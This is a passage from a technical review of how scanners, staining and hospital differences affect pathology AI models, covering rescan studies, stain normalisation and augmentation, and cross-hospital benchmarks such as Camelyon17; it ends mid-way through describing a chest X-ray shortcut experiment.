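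κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the share of scanner pairs that lead to the same predicted class for a slide, averaged over slides. Chance agreement is the agreement expected if classes were assigned at random in the same proportions. κ is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It ranged from about 0.4 for Phikon-v2 on HER2 to 0.85 for CONCHv1.5 on ER.

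The percentage of scanner pairs that agree at a given κ depends on how common each class is. If a model calls half of the slides positive, a κ of 0.4 means that 70% of pairs agree. If it calls only 10% positive, the same κ means that 89% agree, since most of the agreement is on easy negatives. κ also does not measure accuracy, and the ResNet-50 was fairly consistent on HER2 although it predicted HER2 poorly.

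Thiringer and colleagues then plotted each slide's predicted probability on one scanner against its predicted probability on another. If the scanner made no difference, all points would lie on the diagonal. For most scanner pairs, a smooth curve through the points deviated systematically from the diagonal, by an amount that depended on the extractor. For example, when predicting grade 3 on a Hamamatsu scanner and the Ocus20, the curve for H0-mini was further from the diagonal than the curve for CONCHv1.5. Between the two Hamamatsu scanners, both curves lay almost exactly on the diagonal.

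A simplified model shows how the AUC can survive this. Many classifiers end by multiplying the embedding h by a list of weights w and adding a constant b. The result is the log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability. Suppose a new scanner moves every embedding by the same amount δ:

New log-odds = w · (h + δ) + b = old log-odds + w · δ

Every slide's log-odds change by the same number, w · δ. If that number is −0.85, the probabilities change as follows:

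| Log-odds, old scanner | Probability, old scanner | Log-odds, new scanner | Probability, new scanner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.20 | 0.90 | 1.35 | 0.79 |
| 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.00 | 0.50 | −0.85 | 0.30 |
| −2.20 | 0.10 | −3.05 | 0.05 |

The slides stay in the same rank order, so the AUC does not change. But a threshold of 0.5 now flags only the slides that used to score above 0.70. Real embeddings do not all shift equally, and Thiringer and colleagues' models also weight each tile, with weights that may depend on the scanner. Even so, the AUC changes only when a positive and a negative slide swap order, so many scores can shift a lot before the AUC changes much.

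Thiringer and colleagues compared the scanners' predicted probabilities with each other, not with how often patients had the condition. The conclusion about calibration still holds wherever the shift is systematic. If the average predicted probability is 0.40 on one scanner and 0.30 on another, at most one can match the true share of patients with the condition, because the patients are the same. The comparison doesn't show which scanner's average is closer to that share, and both may be wrong, since the models were trained on a different group of patients.

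Gao, Kwon and Ramirez (2026), in *Distilling Pathology Foundation Models for Mitotic Figure Classification*, give an idea of how much a bad threshold can reduce performance. They trained small networks to recognise dividing cells in breast cancer on two scanners and tested them on a third. On one Hamamatsu scanner, a network classified 21% of the cells as dividing when the true share was 35%. Across the three scanners, using the new scanner's labels to help choose the threshold raised the F1 score, which penalises both missed cells and false alarms, from 0.725 to 0.762 without changing the ranking of the cells. However, each scanner had its own 50 patients, so this was not a rescan study, and some of the loss may come from differences between patients.

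Henriksen and colleagues measured changed decisions on a much larger scale, in 2,856 bowel cancer patients. One slide from each patient was scanned on up to five scanners in Norway, and a second was prepared and scanned in Britain. Their models classified patients as having good or poor expected survival. Two images of the same patient led to the same class in 75% of comparisons with Hibou-L, about 82% with Phikon-v2 and 85% to 91% with the other six foundation models. The disagreement overstates the effect of the scanner alone, because in five of the 15 pairs from a full set of six images, the tissue section, its thickness and the laboratory also differ.

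### Size, age and training data

One might expect the newest and largest models to have learned to ignore the scanner. In Thiringer and colleagues' comparison they had not:

| Model | Released | Slides used in training | Result across scanners |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTransPath | July 2022 | over 30,000 | among the most consistent classifications, except on HER2 |
| CONCH | July 2023 | about 20,000, then over a million images with captions | among the best on nearly every measure |
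| Virchow | September 2023 | 1.5 million | lowest Mantel correlation |
| Virchow2 | August 2024 | 3.1 million | no clear improvement on Virchow |
| Phikon-v2 | September 2024 | about 58,000 | lowest match rate |
| UNI2-h | January 2025 | over 350,000 | no consistent improvement on UNI |
| H-Optimus-1 | March 2025 | over 1 million | no clear improvement on H-Optimus-0 in its embeddings |

Virchow2 was trained on about 50 times as many slides as Phikon-v2, yet both were among the least robust extractors. CTransPath is older and smaller than most of the others but was more robust than several of them. The comparison covers only 14 extractors, which differ in many ways at once, so it can't rule out that a larger model or more training data would help if everything else stayed the same. But it shows that a buyer can't infer an extractor's robustness from its size or the amount of data it was trained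 on.

The two vision-language models, CONCH and CONCHv1.5, were the most robust overall. Thiringer and colleagues suggest two explanations. The models trained on figures from medical publications, which are more varied than slides from a few hospitals. The captions also describe the tissue and not the scanner, which may lead a model to attend to the tissue. The experiments can't separate these explanations. CONCHv1.5 started from the weights of UNI, which had some of the largest distances between scanners, so the training on captioned images seems to matter.

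The most robust models did not make the best predictions. UNI and the H-Optimus models had particularly high AUC, while CONCH, CONCHv1.5 and H0-mini were not at the top. H0-mini was generally more consistent than the larger model it was trained to imitate, but its predicted probabilities still shifted between scanners. Thiringer and colleagues did not consider any of the 14 models robust enough to call reliable.

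The ranking also differs from the one in Yajnik and colleagues' corruption tests, where Virchow2 and UNI2 were among the steadier models. The two studies are compatible, because Yajnik and colleagues averaged AUCs, and UNI2-h also had a high AUC on the rescans. But a hospital that picked one of these models for its corruption score would still not know how much the model's embeddings and probabilities change between scanners.

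### Predicting a lung cancer mutation

Carloni, Brattoli and colleagues (2025), in *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive*, studied a harder task, predicting from an H&E slide whether a lung tumour has an EGFR mutation. Patients with such a mutation can often take drugs that target it. The researchers work at Lunit, the South Korean company that also made SCORPION. They scanned 323 specimens on six scanners, one of them at both 20× and 40×, which gave 2,261 images. The correct labels came from genetic tests.

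They measured scanner sensitivity by the coefficient of variation:

CoV = average over specimens of (standard deviation of the scores across scanners / absolute value of their mean)

They also proposed a remedy called ScanGen. It adds a small network that converts the embeddings into new ones, and trains it with a contrastive loss, a penalty that pulls some pairs of embeddings together and pushes others apart. With d for cosine distance, the penalty is:

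(1 − α) · d(same specimen, two scanners)² + α · max(0, r − d(two specimens, same scanner))²

The first term shrinks the distance between two scans of one specimen. On its own it would reward the network for giving every image the same embedding, the fault of the ResNet-50 above. The second term prevents this by penalising different specimens that are closer than r. Carloni and colleagues used 54 of the rescanned specimens for this training and 45 for tuning, and learned the mutation task itself from 1,144 public slides. The remaining 224 specimens were the test:

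| Foundation model | AUC, ordinary training | AUC, with ScanGen | Scanner CoV, ordinary training | Scanner CoV, with ScanGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phikon | 0.738 | 0.768 | 0.389 | 0.121 |
| UNI | 0.733 | 0.744 | 0.401 | 0.318 |
| Virchow | 0.744 | 0.758 | 0.443 | 0.206 |
| Prov-GigaPath | 0.736 | 0.770 | 0.450 | 0.414 |
| H-Optimus-0 | 0.821 | 0.835 | 0.324 | 0.215 |

All five models were sensitive to the scanner, and the loss reduced the variation by between 8% and 69%. The gains in AUC are small for a test on 224 specimens, but there is no sign that greater consistency reduced accuracy. Scores varied less when only the magnification changed, with CoVs of 0.116 to 0.174 before ScanGen, though two scores also tend to vary less than six.

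The CoV is a fragile measure here because it divides by the mean, and Carloni and colleagues calculated it from log-odds, which are 0 when the probability is 0.5. A specimen with mean log-odds of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.2 contributes 0.1 to the average, while one with the same standard deviation and a mean of 0.1 contributes 2. A few borderline cases can therefore dominate the average, and differences between models may partly reflect how many borderline cases each one has.

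The main results also come from scanners that ScanGen had trained on. When Carloni and colleagues trained it on only three scanner types and tested it on all six, consistency still improved by 27%, and the benefit levelled off at five training types. The worst training combinations most often contained both Leica scanners, which had the most similar colours in the SCORPION measurements. This suggests that a second scanner adds little if it resembles the first.

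A product from the same company did better on what appear to be the same 323 specimens. Park, Shin and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Learning Predicts EGFR Mutation Status from Histology Images*, combined several models built on three foundation models and trained them on 11,894 slides from at least five types of scanner. With one fixed threshold, the results from five of the six scanners agreed in 90.4% of cases. Correlations between scores from different scanners ranged from 0.867 to 0.951. The larger and more varied training set may explain the improvement, but the two papers use different measures. Correlations also can't reveal the kind of shift that Thiringer and colleagues found, because adding the same amount to every score from a scanner doesn't change the correlation.

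### Outlining tissue

SCORPION tests a different kind of output, a map that marks each pixel as cancer, the supporting tissue around it or background. Ryu and colleagues trained a network to produce these maps using images from two of the five scanners. They then compared its maps of the same region on different scanners by the Dice score, which is twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two areas. A score of 100 means identical maps. The five scanners form ten pairs, and Ryu and colleagues report the score for the worst pair as well as the average, since a hospital may own those two scanners.

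| Training | Average of the ten pairs | Worst pair |
|---|---|---|
| Random blur, noise and flips | 84.9 | 75.6 |
| The same, with random colour changes | 86.8 | 78.7 |
| The same, with colour changes modelled on stains | 88.5 | 81.9 |
| The same, with stain-like changes and a penalty for inconsistent maps | 90.2 | 84.9 |

Ryu and colleagues trained all four versions of the network on blur and noise, two of the most common corruptions, but the first version's maps still changed considerably between scanners. Changing colours helped further. They did not train a network without blur and noise, so it is unknown how much these helped, but they were clearly not enough to make the maps consistent. When the penalty was too strong, the network drifted towards maps that were consistent but wrong, so accuracy needs to be tested as well as consistency.

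Some models handle new scanners well. *Generalisation of automatic tumour segmentation in histopathological whole-slide images* reports average Dice scores between 82.9% and 84.6% on one group of patients scanned with five scanners. These scores measure agreement with a reference outline, so they do not show whether the model made the same mistakes on each scanner. *Mind the Gap* (2022), an earlier rescan study, found large differences between scanners in tumour outlining. All its models did worst on the CS2 scanner, even though they had trained on images from it. A scanner can therefore cause difficulty because its images are poorly suited to the task, not only because they are new to the model.

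### What stays out of view

Rescanning a slide doesn't change its stain, so it cannot measure the effect of another laboratory's staining. Chai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation*, trained models to recognise 14 kinds of soft-tissue tumour on slides from one London hospital. With the UNI2 foundation model, average accuracy fell from 94% on new slides from that hospital to 84% on slides that mostly came from 73 other hospitals. Both sets were scanned on Aperio scanners. The patients differed as well as the stains, but rescanning the London slides would not have revealed any of the drop.

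The effect of a scanner may also depend on the stain. For example, a scanner that suppresses pale pink might do more harm in a laboratory that stains lightly. Testing this requires varying both the staining and the scanner. Thiringer and colleagues' slides all came from one hospital, but Chai and colleagues sent sections of the same tumours to 30 hospitals for staining and scanned them on three scanners.

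Rescanning the same slides excludes differences between patients by design. A rescan can show that the probabilities changed, but estimating how many extra false alarms this would cause in a screening programme where cancer is rare also requires the local prevalence. A rescan also cannot show whether the scanner affects some groups of patients more than others if the slides do not include those groups. Thiringer and colleagues studied only breast cancer and mention this as a limitation.

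Most rescanning experiments also test each scanner at only one point in time. Lamps age and manufacturers update their software, and measuring those effects would require scanning the same slides again months or years later, with some allowance for fading. The near-identical results from the two Hamamatsu units suggest that copies of the same scanner differ little, but they cover only two copies of one model.

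Finally, the results depend on which scanners are tested. In Thiringer and colleagues' study, the match rate for one extractor could be nearly perfect for one pair of scanners and 26% for another, so an average over pairs would change if other scanners were chosen. Leica scanners, which Carloni and colleagues describe as leading the American market together with Philips, were not among the five. A hospital that buys a scanner outside the tested set can scan some of its own slides on both the old and the new machine. Such pairs can also be used to train a correction. Hou and Huang (2026) did this with SCORPION in *One-Slide Calibration of Pathology Foundation Models*, reducing the distance between scanners' embeddings by 16% to 39%.

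## Staining and the experiments that vary it

A laboratory can scan the same slide on five machines, but it normally has to cut five sections to compare five stains. Neighbouring sections contain slightly different cells, so experiments on staining can't isolate the effect of the stain as cleanly as rescans isolate the effect of the scanner.

### Why H&E slides differ

The amount of dye in a section depends partly on how long the section stays in the bath. Dunn and colleagues stained a uniform film in place of tissue and found that the film took up dye in proportion to time (a correlation of 0.99), and that human liver tissue behaved much the same way. Washing then removes some of the dye, so a hurried rinse leaves a darker slide. Technicians rinse excess hematoxylin out of the background, often with weak acid, and the alcohol that dries the section draws out some eosin.

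The dyes also vary. Hematoxylin comes in several formulations, and a bath weakens as slides pass through it until somebody replaces it. A thick section holds more dye than a thin one, and finished slides fade with light and age. Most of these things change from day to day within one laboratory. *Color standardization and optimization in whole slide imaging* describes an experiment in which the ratio of hematoxylin to eosin differed by an average of 0.47% between slides of the same tissue stained on one day, and by 8.32% between slides stained on different days.

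### Does staining count as measurement?

Staining changes the specimen before any instrument records it. If the specimen is what is being measured, a scanner that records a pale slide as pale is accurate, and the shift is in the specimen. Thiringer and colleagues therefore treat laboratory processing and scanners as separate sources of variation. A poor stain can also hide detail that no scanner could recover. According to *Virtual Evaluation of Hematoxylin & Eosin via Digital Pathology Survey (VEED) Project*, too much hematoxylin obscures the fine grain of the nuclei, and too much eosin obscures the colour and detail of the nuclear stain.

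Laboratories stain tissue because an unstained section is almost invisible, and the patient's disease is the same whichever batch of dye they use. But variation in staining can change a computed measurement of that disease. *Reliable computational quantification of liver fibrosis is compromised by inherent staining variation* shows this for dyes that colour scar tissue. It compared computed scores from stained slides with measurements from a type of microscopy that needs no stain. Pathologists' estimates by eye agreed better with the stain-free measurements than the computed scores did. The paper proposes standard protocols, control tissue and colour calibration, which are also used to keep instruments accurate.

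The second argument is stronger as long as the model's task is to describe the patient. In Castro and colleagues' notation, staining is then part of P(X∣Z), the step from anatomy to image. But it is worth splitting that step in two. If T is the stained section on the glass, then:

P(X∣Z) = Σ P(X∣T) · P(T∣Z), summed over all possible stained sections

The laboratory determines P(T∣Z) and the scanner determines P(X∣T). A rescan study changes only P(X∣T).

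### From dye to pixel values

The Beer-Lambert law describes how dye absorbs light. If I₀ is the brightness of bare glass (255 in an ordinary image file) and I is the brightness of a pixel, the optical density is:

OD = −log₁₀(I/I₀)

An optical density of 1 means that a tenth of the light gets through, and 2 means a hundredth. Optical density is useful because it is proportional to the amount of dye, and because the densities of two dyes in the same place add up. Each pixel has three densities, one each for red, green and blue, so a table of stain colours multiplied by the amounts of hematoxylin (h) and eosin (e) gives the pixel. With typical values for the two dyes:

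OD(red) = 0.65h + 0.07e

OD(green) = 0.70h + 0.99e

OD(blue) = 0.29h + 0.11e

Take a pixel in a nucleus with h = 0.6 and e = 0.2. Its densities are 0.404, 0.618 and 0.196, and 255 × 10^(−OD) gives a red value of 101, a green value of 61 and a blue value of 162, which is a blue-purple. Now suppose the laboratory uses 50% more hematoxylin, or that software instead darkens the whole image to 80% of its brightness:

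| Pixel | Original (red, green, blue) | 50% more hematoxylin | 80% brightness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nucleus (h = 0.6, e = 0.2) | 101, 61, 162 | 64, 38, 133 | 80, 49, 130 |
| Surrounding tissue (h = 0, e = 0.4) | 239, 102, 230 | 239, 102, 230 | 191, 82, 184 |
| Bare glass | 255, 255, 255 | 255, 255, 255 | 204, 204, 204 |

The brightness change adds 0.097 to every density in the image. The stronger stain changes only one of the three pixels, the nucleus, where it removes 36% of the red light but only 18% of the blue. A corruption test that varies brightness therefore does not reproduce a change of stain, even if both make the nuclei darker.

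A change of scanner can imitate one much better. Suppose a second scanner applies a different gamma correction, which raises I/I₀ to the power γ. Then:

−log₁₀((I/I₀)^γ) = γ · OD

Every density is multiplied by γ, exactly as it would be if the section held γ times as much of both dyes or were γ times as thick. We can't tell which of these three changes happened from the colours of one image.

The linear model is approximate because the law behind it is exact only for light of a single wavelength, and each colour channel of a sensor covers a broad band. Where almost no light gets through, I is close to 0, and a small error in I becomes a large error in density. Schoenpflug and colleagues add that blood, dead tissue and heavily pigmented areas do not fit a mixture of two dyes. Changing h and e in software does not change the shapes in the image, so it cannot reproduce the effects of fixation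 or section thickness on the cells.

### Stain normalisation

Stain normalisation recolours every image to match a reference slide. The best-known method, which Marc Macenko and colleagues published in 2009, works like this:

1. Convert the pixels to optical densities and discard those that are nearly transparent.
2. Treat each remaining pixel as a point in three dimensions. If only two dyes are present, the points lie close to a plane, which a standard technique called singular value decomposition finds.
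3. Measure the direction of each point within the plane. The directions at the two edges of the cloud are the colours of the nearly pure dyes. To avoid stray pixels, the method takes points just inside the edges.
4. Solve for the amounts of hematoxylin and eosin in each pixel.
5. Rescale the amounts so that a high percentile matches the reference slide.
6. Recombine the amounts with the reference slide's dye colours and convert the result back to an ordinary image.

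Correcting the stain can help a great deal when a program relies on colour alone. *Color standardization and optimization in whole slide imaging* describes software that sorted pixels into nuclei, cytoplasm (the rest of the cell), red blood cells and background. The correction raised the software's accuracy from 62% to 97% on cytoplasm and from 71% to 83% on nuclei.

But step 5 can remove information about the disease. Tumour nuclei are often darker than healthy ones because they contain more DNA. Suppose a benign slide and a malignant slide are stained with the same batch, and the high percentile of the hematoxylin values is 1.0 on the benign slide and 1.5 on the malignant one. Normalisation scales both to the reference value, which removes the difference. The method can't distinguish a slide with more dye from a slide with more tissue that binds dye, so it is safe only if the slides contain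 a similar mix of tissue.

*AI-assisted histomorphological stratification of endometrial cancer* (2026) reports a case in which normalisation made predictions worse. Its models predicted molecular subtypes of cancer of the womb lining, and were tested on slides from 289 patients at a hospital that had supplied no training data. Normalising the slides with Macenko's method lowered the average AUC from 0.761 to 0.688 with the foundation model UNI and from 0.753 to 0.701 with CTransPath. On unnormalised images, the choice between two scanners changed the AUC by less than 0.01, a much smaller effect than that of normalisation. Normalisation may have erased signs of disease, or it may have produced colours that the foundation models handle badly.

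There is also evidence that models can ignore most stain differences without losing useful information. Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026), in *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, made ten foundation models less sensitive to stain and scanner, and overall performance improved. They conclude that these differences are mostly a nuisance. Their method changes the model rather than the image, so it doesn't have to make every slide equally dark.

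### Stain augmentation

Augmentation adds colour variation instead of removing it. Developers randomly recolour the training images so that the network learns not to depend on one stain. For H&E, software separates the two dyes as above, changes the amount of each independently and converts the result back. The hospital then doesn't have to process its images before using the model.

Tellez, Litjens and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying the effects of data augmentation and stain color normalization*, made the first systematic comparison. They trained 760 small networks on four tasks, always with slides from one Dutch hospital, and tested them on nine sets of images that looked different. Eight came from elsewhere, and one came from the same hospital with different staining and scanning. They ranked 38 combinations of normalisation and augmentation on each set. These are some of the AUCs:

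| Normalisation | Augmentation | Lymph nodes, Utrecht | Prostate, same hospital | Bowel, another laboratory | Average rank of 38 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Rotation and mirroring | 0.406 | 0.631 | 0.556 | 37.6 |
| None | The same, with shape, blur, noise, brightness and contrast | 0.177 | 0.936 | 0.684 | 36.2 |
| None | The same, with small changes of dye | 0.968 | 0.957 | 0.973 | 1.2 |
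| Macenko | Rotation and mirroring | 0.902 | 0.753 | 0.903 | 32.8 |
| Macenko | All, with large changes of hue and saturation | 0.943 | 0.865 | 0.961 | 13.9 |
| Greyscale | All except colour | 0.961 | 0.939 | 0.972 | 12.2 |

Varying the dyes slightly, without normalisation, gave the best result. Varying only blur, noise, brightness and contrast left the network with an AUC of 0.177 on the Utrecht slides. This is far worse than guessing, so the network had learned a colour rule that tended to give the wrong answer there. General changes of hue and saturation worked about as well as changes designed for H&E. Neither of the two older normalisation methods beat removing the colour, and Tellez and colleagues suspected that these methods hide useful features. Macenko's method was also slow, taking 111 minutes for a large slide.

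These results are now mainly of historical interest, because Tellez and colleagues trained every network from scratch, while most developers today build on a foundation model. Schoenpflug and colleagues note that augmentation has less influence with a foundation model, because its embeddings already limit what the final classifier can learn.

Gao, Sagawa and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations*, explain why it matters which features developers randomise. Some things that differ between hospitals are useless for diagnosis, such as stain colour. Others are useful, such as tissue features related to the stage of the cancer, which differ because the hospitals treat different patients. They analysed a simple linear model with unlimited examples from D training hospitals and p features that vary between hospitals. The average extra error at new hospitals,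 compared with the best possible model, is:

| What the augmentation randomises | Extra error |
|---|---|
| Nothing that differs between hospitals | at least K · (1 − D/p) |
| Everything that differs between hospitals | K |
| Only the useless differences | shrinks roughly as log(D)/D once D is large enough |

K is a constant that depends on how much the useful features matter. With three hospitals and 505 features, the value in the first row is at least 99% of K, however many slides each hospital supplies. Random recolouring can remove the correlation between colour and disease from a network's training data, which adding more slides from the same hospitals can't do.

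Gao and colleagues then used software to randomly change the dye amounts in Camelyon17 images, training on three hospitals and testing on an unseen one. This reached 90.5% accuracy, compared with 75.3% for the best competing method. The theory did not guarantee this success, because three hospitals are too few for the favourable result in the third row to apply. With CLIP, a much larger pretrained model, accuracy rose only from 96.0% to 97.1%. Colour was clearly a major obstacle for the smaller network, but it is unclear from this test whether the colour differences came from staining or scanning, because the software changes imitate some effects of both.

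### Separating the stain from the scanner

To separate the effects of staining from those of the imaging device, researchers have to vary both. Ochi, Komura and colleagues (2024) did this in PLISM, a dataset described in *Registered multi-device/staining histology image dataset for domain-agnostic machine learning models*. They put small pieces of 46 human tissues on each of 13 slides, stained each slide with a different H&E recipe, and photographed every slide with seven scanners and six smartphones. The time in hematoxylin ranged from half a minute to about a day. They then used software to align the images. The scanner images alone cover 3,417 locations, each in 91 versions, one for every combination of recipe and scanner.

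The alignment is much less exact between stains than between devices. Matching points in neighbouring sections were typically 43 micrometres apart, which is several cell widths. Each recipe also has only one slide, so an unusually thick section would look like an effect of the recipe.

Ochi and colleagues compared how much the staining recipe and the device contributed to variation in colour. Schoenpflug and colleagues later analysed the same dataset, leaving out the smartphones and the two recipes that used hematoxylin overnight. The stain's share below is its fraction of the combined variation due to stain and device. For Schoenpflug and colleagues, the share is a rough estimate calculated from the squares of their standard deviations.

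| Analysis | Property | Variation from stain | Variation from device | Stain's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ochi and colleagues (sums of squares) | Hue | 332.7 | 947.5 | 26% |
| | Saturation | 360.3 | 165.7 | 68% |
| | Brightness | 318.9 | 120.7 | 73% |
| Schoenpflug and colleagues (standard deviations) | Angle between the dye colours | 3.7° | 1.9° | 79% |
| | Strength of hematoxylin | 0.47 | 0.56 | 41% |
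| | Strength of eosin | 0.25 | 0.28 | 44% |

Schoenpflug and colleagues' March 2026 preprint swaps the stain and scanner numbers in the last three pairs, and the August journal version corrects this.

The share depends on the property and on what the researchers included. Smartphones differ from scanners mainly in hue, which helps explain the device's large share for that property, and one overnight recipe had very unusual saturation and brightness. The 79% partly reflects the design, because Ochi and colleagues chose recipes that made the two dyes look as similar or as distinct as possible. Hospitals with more ordinary recipes would probably see a smaller share. Still, scanners changed the apparent strength of the dyes at least as much as a wide range of recipes did, which is to be expected if the scanners apply different brightness curves.

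Chai and colleagues used real hospital stains instead of selected recipes. In their experiment with 30 hospitals and three scanners, each hospital used its usual method to stain neighbouring sections from the same 14 tumours, each of a different type. When they estimated the two dye colours in each of the 1,243 images and plotted them, the images grouped mainly by scanner rather than by laboratory. Images from the Aperio scanner formed a tight group, while those from the 3DHistech were widely spread.

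The two analyses measure different things, so this result need not contradict the 79%. A scanner that shifts both dye colours in the same direction moves an image to another part of Chai and colleagues' plot but can leave the angle between the dyes unchanged. Ordinary hospital stains may also differ less from one another than the recipes in PLISM do.

Results from embeddings are similarly mixed. In Chai and colleagues' images, embeddings from UNI2 grouped by scanner within each tumour type but not visibly by laboratory. Embeddings from TITAN, which summarises a whole slide at once, hardly separated by scanner either. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) used PLISM to test seven foundation models, before any fine-tuning, on finding the matching tissue location among 256 candidates. The models succeeded in 75% to 98%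 of cases when only the scanner changed and in 56% to 83% when only the stain changed, and every model did worse with the change of stain. Some of that gap must come from the neighbouring sections, which would not match perfectly even with identical stains.

For a hospital, the effect on diagnoses matters more than the effect on colours. Chai and colleagues' accuracy tests only partly support their claim that scanners are a dominant source of lost performance. When they trained classifiers on slides from one scanner and tested them on another, accuracy fell noticeably for CONCHv1.5, Virchow and PRISM but stayed high for UNI2 and TITAN. UNI2 and TITAN did worse on slides from other hospitals and other patients, even though the scanner was the same. TITAN's average accuracy across tumour types fell from 93% to 87%, and an ordinary ResNet-50's fell from 82% to 47%. Adding 121 of the outside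 slides to the training data significantly improved UNI2, CONCHv1.5 and two other models, but not TITAN, Virchow or PRISM.

Schoenpflug and colleagues avoided the problem of different patients by simulating the stain. They took slides from 738 bowel cancer patients, separated the dyes and recombined them to match four extremes in PLISM. They then ran 306 models that detect microsatellite instability:

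| Simulated stain | Median change in AUC (points) | Largest fall in AUC (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | −0.5 | 4.5 |
| Strong | +0.1 | 4.4 |
| Dye colours more distinct | −0.1 | 3.2 |
| Dye colours more similar | −0.6 | 7.8 |

The typical effect was small, but some models lost a lot of AUC, especially when the two dyes looked alike. A high AUC on the original slides did little to identify these models, since the correlation between a model's AUC and how much it varied across stains was only −0.28. The simulated extremes were realistic, because the real slides already varied about as much in dye strength. Schoenpflug and colleagues measured only AUC, which they note could miss changes in calibration.

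## Comparisons across hospitals, where equipment and patients differ together

Rescans and staining experiments keep the patients fixed. The more common test of a medical model is to train it at some hospitals and test it at others. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a collection of ten tests of distribution shift from medicine and other fields, calls an independent test set from another hospital the gold standard. Such a test set directly measures what a buyer wants to know, which is how the model performs with another hospital's equipment and patients.

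If the model does worse at the new hospital, though, the buyer can't tell why from the result. The equipment, the patients, the severity and rate of disease, and the labelling can all differ at once, and the test measures only their combined effect.

Patients can differ greatly between hospitals. *Towards interpretable prediction of recurrence risk in breast cancer* trains models on patients from North Carolina, 52% of them Black, with an average age of 51.5. Its outside test group is 16% Black, with an average age of 58.6. Differences in labels can matter as much. In *Deep learning for classification of pediatric chest radiographs by WHO's standardized methodology*, a model did better on outside X-rays than on those from its own study because the outside set had more images on which the human readers agreed. Data collected later can differ for still other reasons. *Assessment of a deep learning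 model for COVID-19 classification on chest radiographs* reports that a model's AUC fell from 0.76 to 0.67 on a newer set of X-rays, and discusses vaccination, age, sex and severity of disease as possible reasons.

### Camelyon17

The standard example in pathology is Camelyon17, whose lymph-node slides come from breast cancer patients at five Dutch centres. Litjens, Bandi and colleagues (2018), in *1399 H&E-stained sentinel lymph node sections of breast cancer patients*, describe how they assembled it. They drew slides at random from each centre's records but deliberately included more with metastases, since most lymph nodes have none. These are the 100 training slides from each centre:

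| Centre | Scanner | No metastasis | Over 2 mm | About 0.2 to 2 mm | Smaller |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radboud | 3DHistech | 60 | 19 | 13 | 8 |
| Canisius-Wilhelmina | 3DHistech | 64 | 15 | 10 | 11 |
| Rijnstate | 3DHistech | 60 | 11 | 22 | 7 |
| Utrecht | Hamamatsu | 75 | 15 | 8 | 2 |
| LabPON | Philips | 64 | 25 | 4 | 7 |

Radboud scanned the slides from the first three centres on its own machine. A difference between those three can't come from the scanner model, so it must come from tissue preparation, staining, the patients or the selection of slides. Metastasis size also varies between centres. At LabPON, 25 of the 36 slides with tumour contain a metastasis larger than 2 millimetres, compared with 11 of 40 at Rijnstate.

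Koh and colleagues turned part of this collection into a test for general machine-learning methods. They cut the 50 slides with detailed tumour outlines, ten from each of five hospitals, into about 450,000 small patches. A model must decide whether the middle of a patch contains tumour. Developers train the model on three hospitals, use a fourth to choose settings, and test it on the fifth. Koh and colleagues chose the test hospital because its patches looked the most distinctive, so the result probably overstates the effect of an average change of hospital.

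Their network classified 93.2% of patches correctly at the training hospitals, 84.9% at the fourth hospital and 70.3% at the fifth. The last figure varied widely, with a standard deviation of 6.4 points across ten training runs that differed only in their random starting point. Three methods designed to make a model less dependent on the hospital did no better, with average accuracies between 59.5% and 68.4%.

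Koh and colleagues then moved one slide from the fifth hospital into the training data. Accuracy on the other nine slides rose from 71.0% to 82.9%. They conclude that the earlier loss came from the shift and not from unusually difficult slides. The gain is also weak evidence that the stain and scanner contributed more to the loss than the patients did, because a network can learn a good deal about a hospital's stain and scanner from one slide but very little about the range of its patients.

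Eastwood and colleagues describe the dataset as a measurement shift, and *An autonomous agent for auditing and improving the reliability of clinical AI* (2025) similarly says that it captures variability in stain and scanner between laboratories. There is good evidence that colour is the main difficulty, such as the large gain from random recolouring in Gao, Sagawa and colleagues' experiment. Koh and colleagues also name staining as the primary source of variation, but they list patient populations among the possible differences between hospitals.

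In their version of Camelyon17, half of the patches in each part of the data contain tumour, so prevalence can't change. But the size and type of the metastases can still differ, and ten slides are a small sample of any hospital's patients. The shift in Camelyon17 is probably mostly, but not purely, a measurement shift.

### How a hospital's signature becomes a shortcut

Models can use a hospital's technical signature as a shortcut, just as some used the markers on portable X-rays. *Artificial intelligence in digital pathology*, a review, warns that the problem can be especially serious when technical features are correlated with disease or with the kind of patient. Bayes' theorem shows why training encourages the shortcut. If the appearance of the tissue and the hospital's technical signature are independent once the diagnosis is known, then:

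Odds of tumour = odds of tumour at that hospital × strength of the evidence in the tissue

Suppose that 10% of the training slides from hospital A contain tumour and 90% of those from hospital B do. The tissue on a new slide is four times as likely to occur with tumour as without it. A model that can recognise the hospital should give these answers:

| Apparent origin of the slide | Odds before looking at the tissue | Odds afterwards | Probability of tumour |
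|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 1 to 9 | 4 to 9 | 31% |
| Hospital B | 9 to 1 | 36 to 1 | 97% |
| Unknown, half of slides contain tumour | 1 to 1 | 4 to 1 | 80% |

The first two answers are correct for slides from A and B, so using the signature improves the model's score in a test at those hospitals. But at a third hospital that stains like A, where half of the slides contain tumour, the model outputs 31% when it should output 80%, so it misses the tumour at a threshold of 0.5.

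*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) describes this problem in chest X-rays. The study used 158,323 images from three American sources: the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. The labels recorded pneumonia in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana images. Ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, without using any information about the lungs, gave an AUC of 0.861.

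A network trained on images from both Mount Sinai and NIH reached an AUC of 0.931 on a mixture of new images from the two, but only 0.815 on images from Indiana. It still did no worse in Indiana than on either training source alone, where its AUC was 0.805 for Mount Sinai and 0.733 for NIH. The score on the mixture was higher because most pairs of a sick and a healthy patient came from different hospitals, and recognising the hospital was enough to rank them correctly.

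To test the explanation, Zech and colleagues assembled five training groups of 20,000 patients, half from each source. Pneumonia affected 5% of each whole group, but they varied how the cases were divided between the hospitals:

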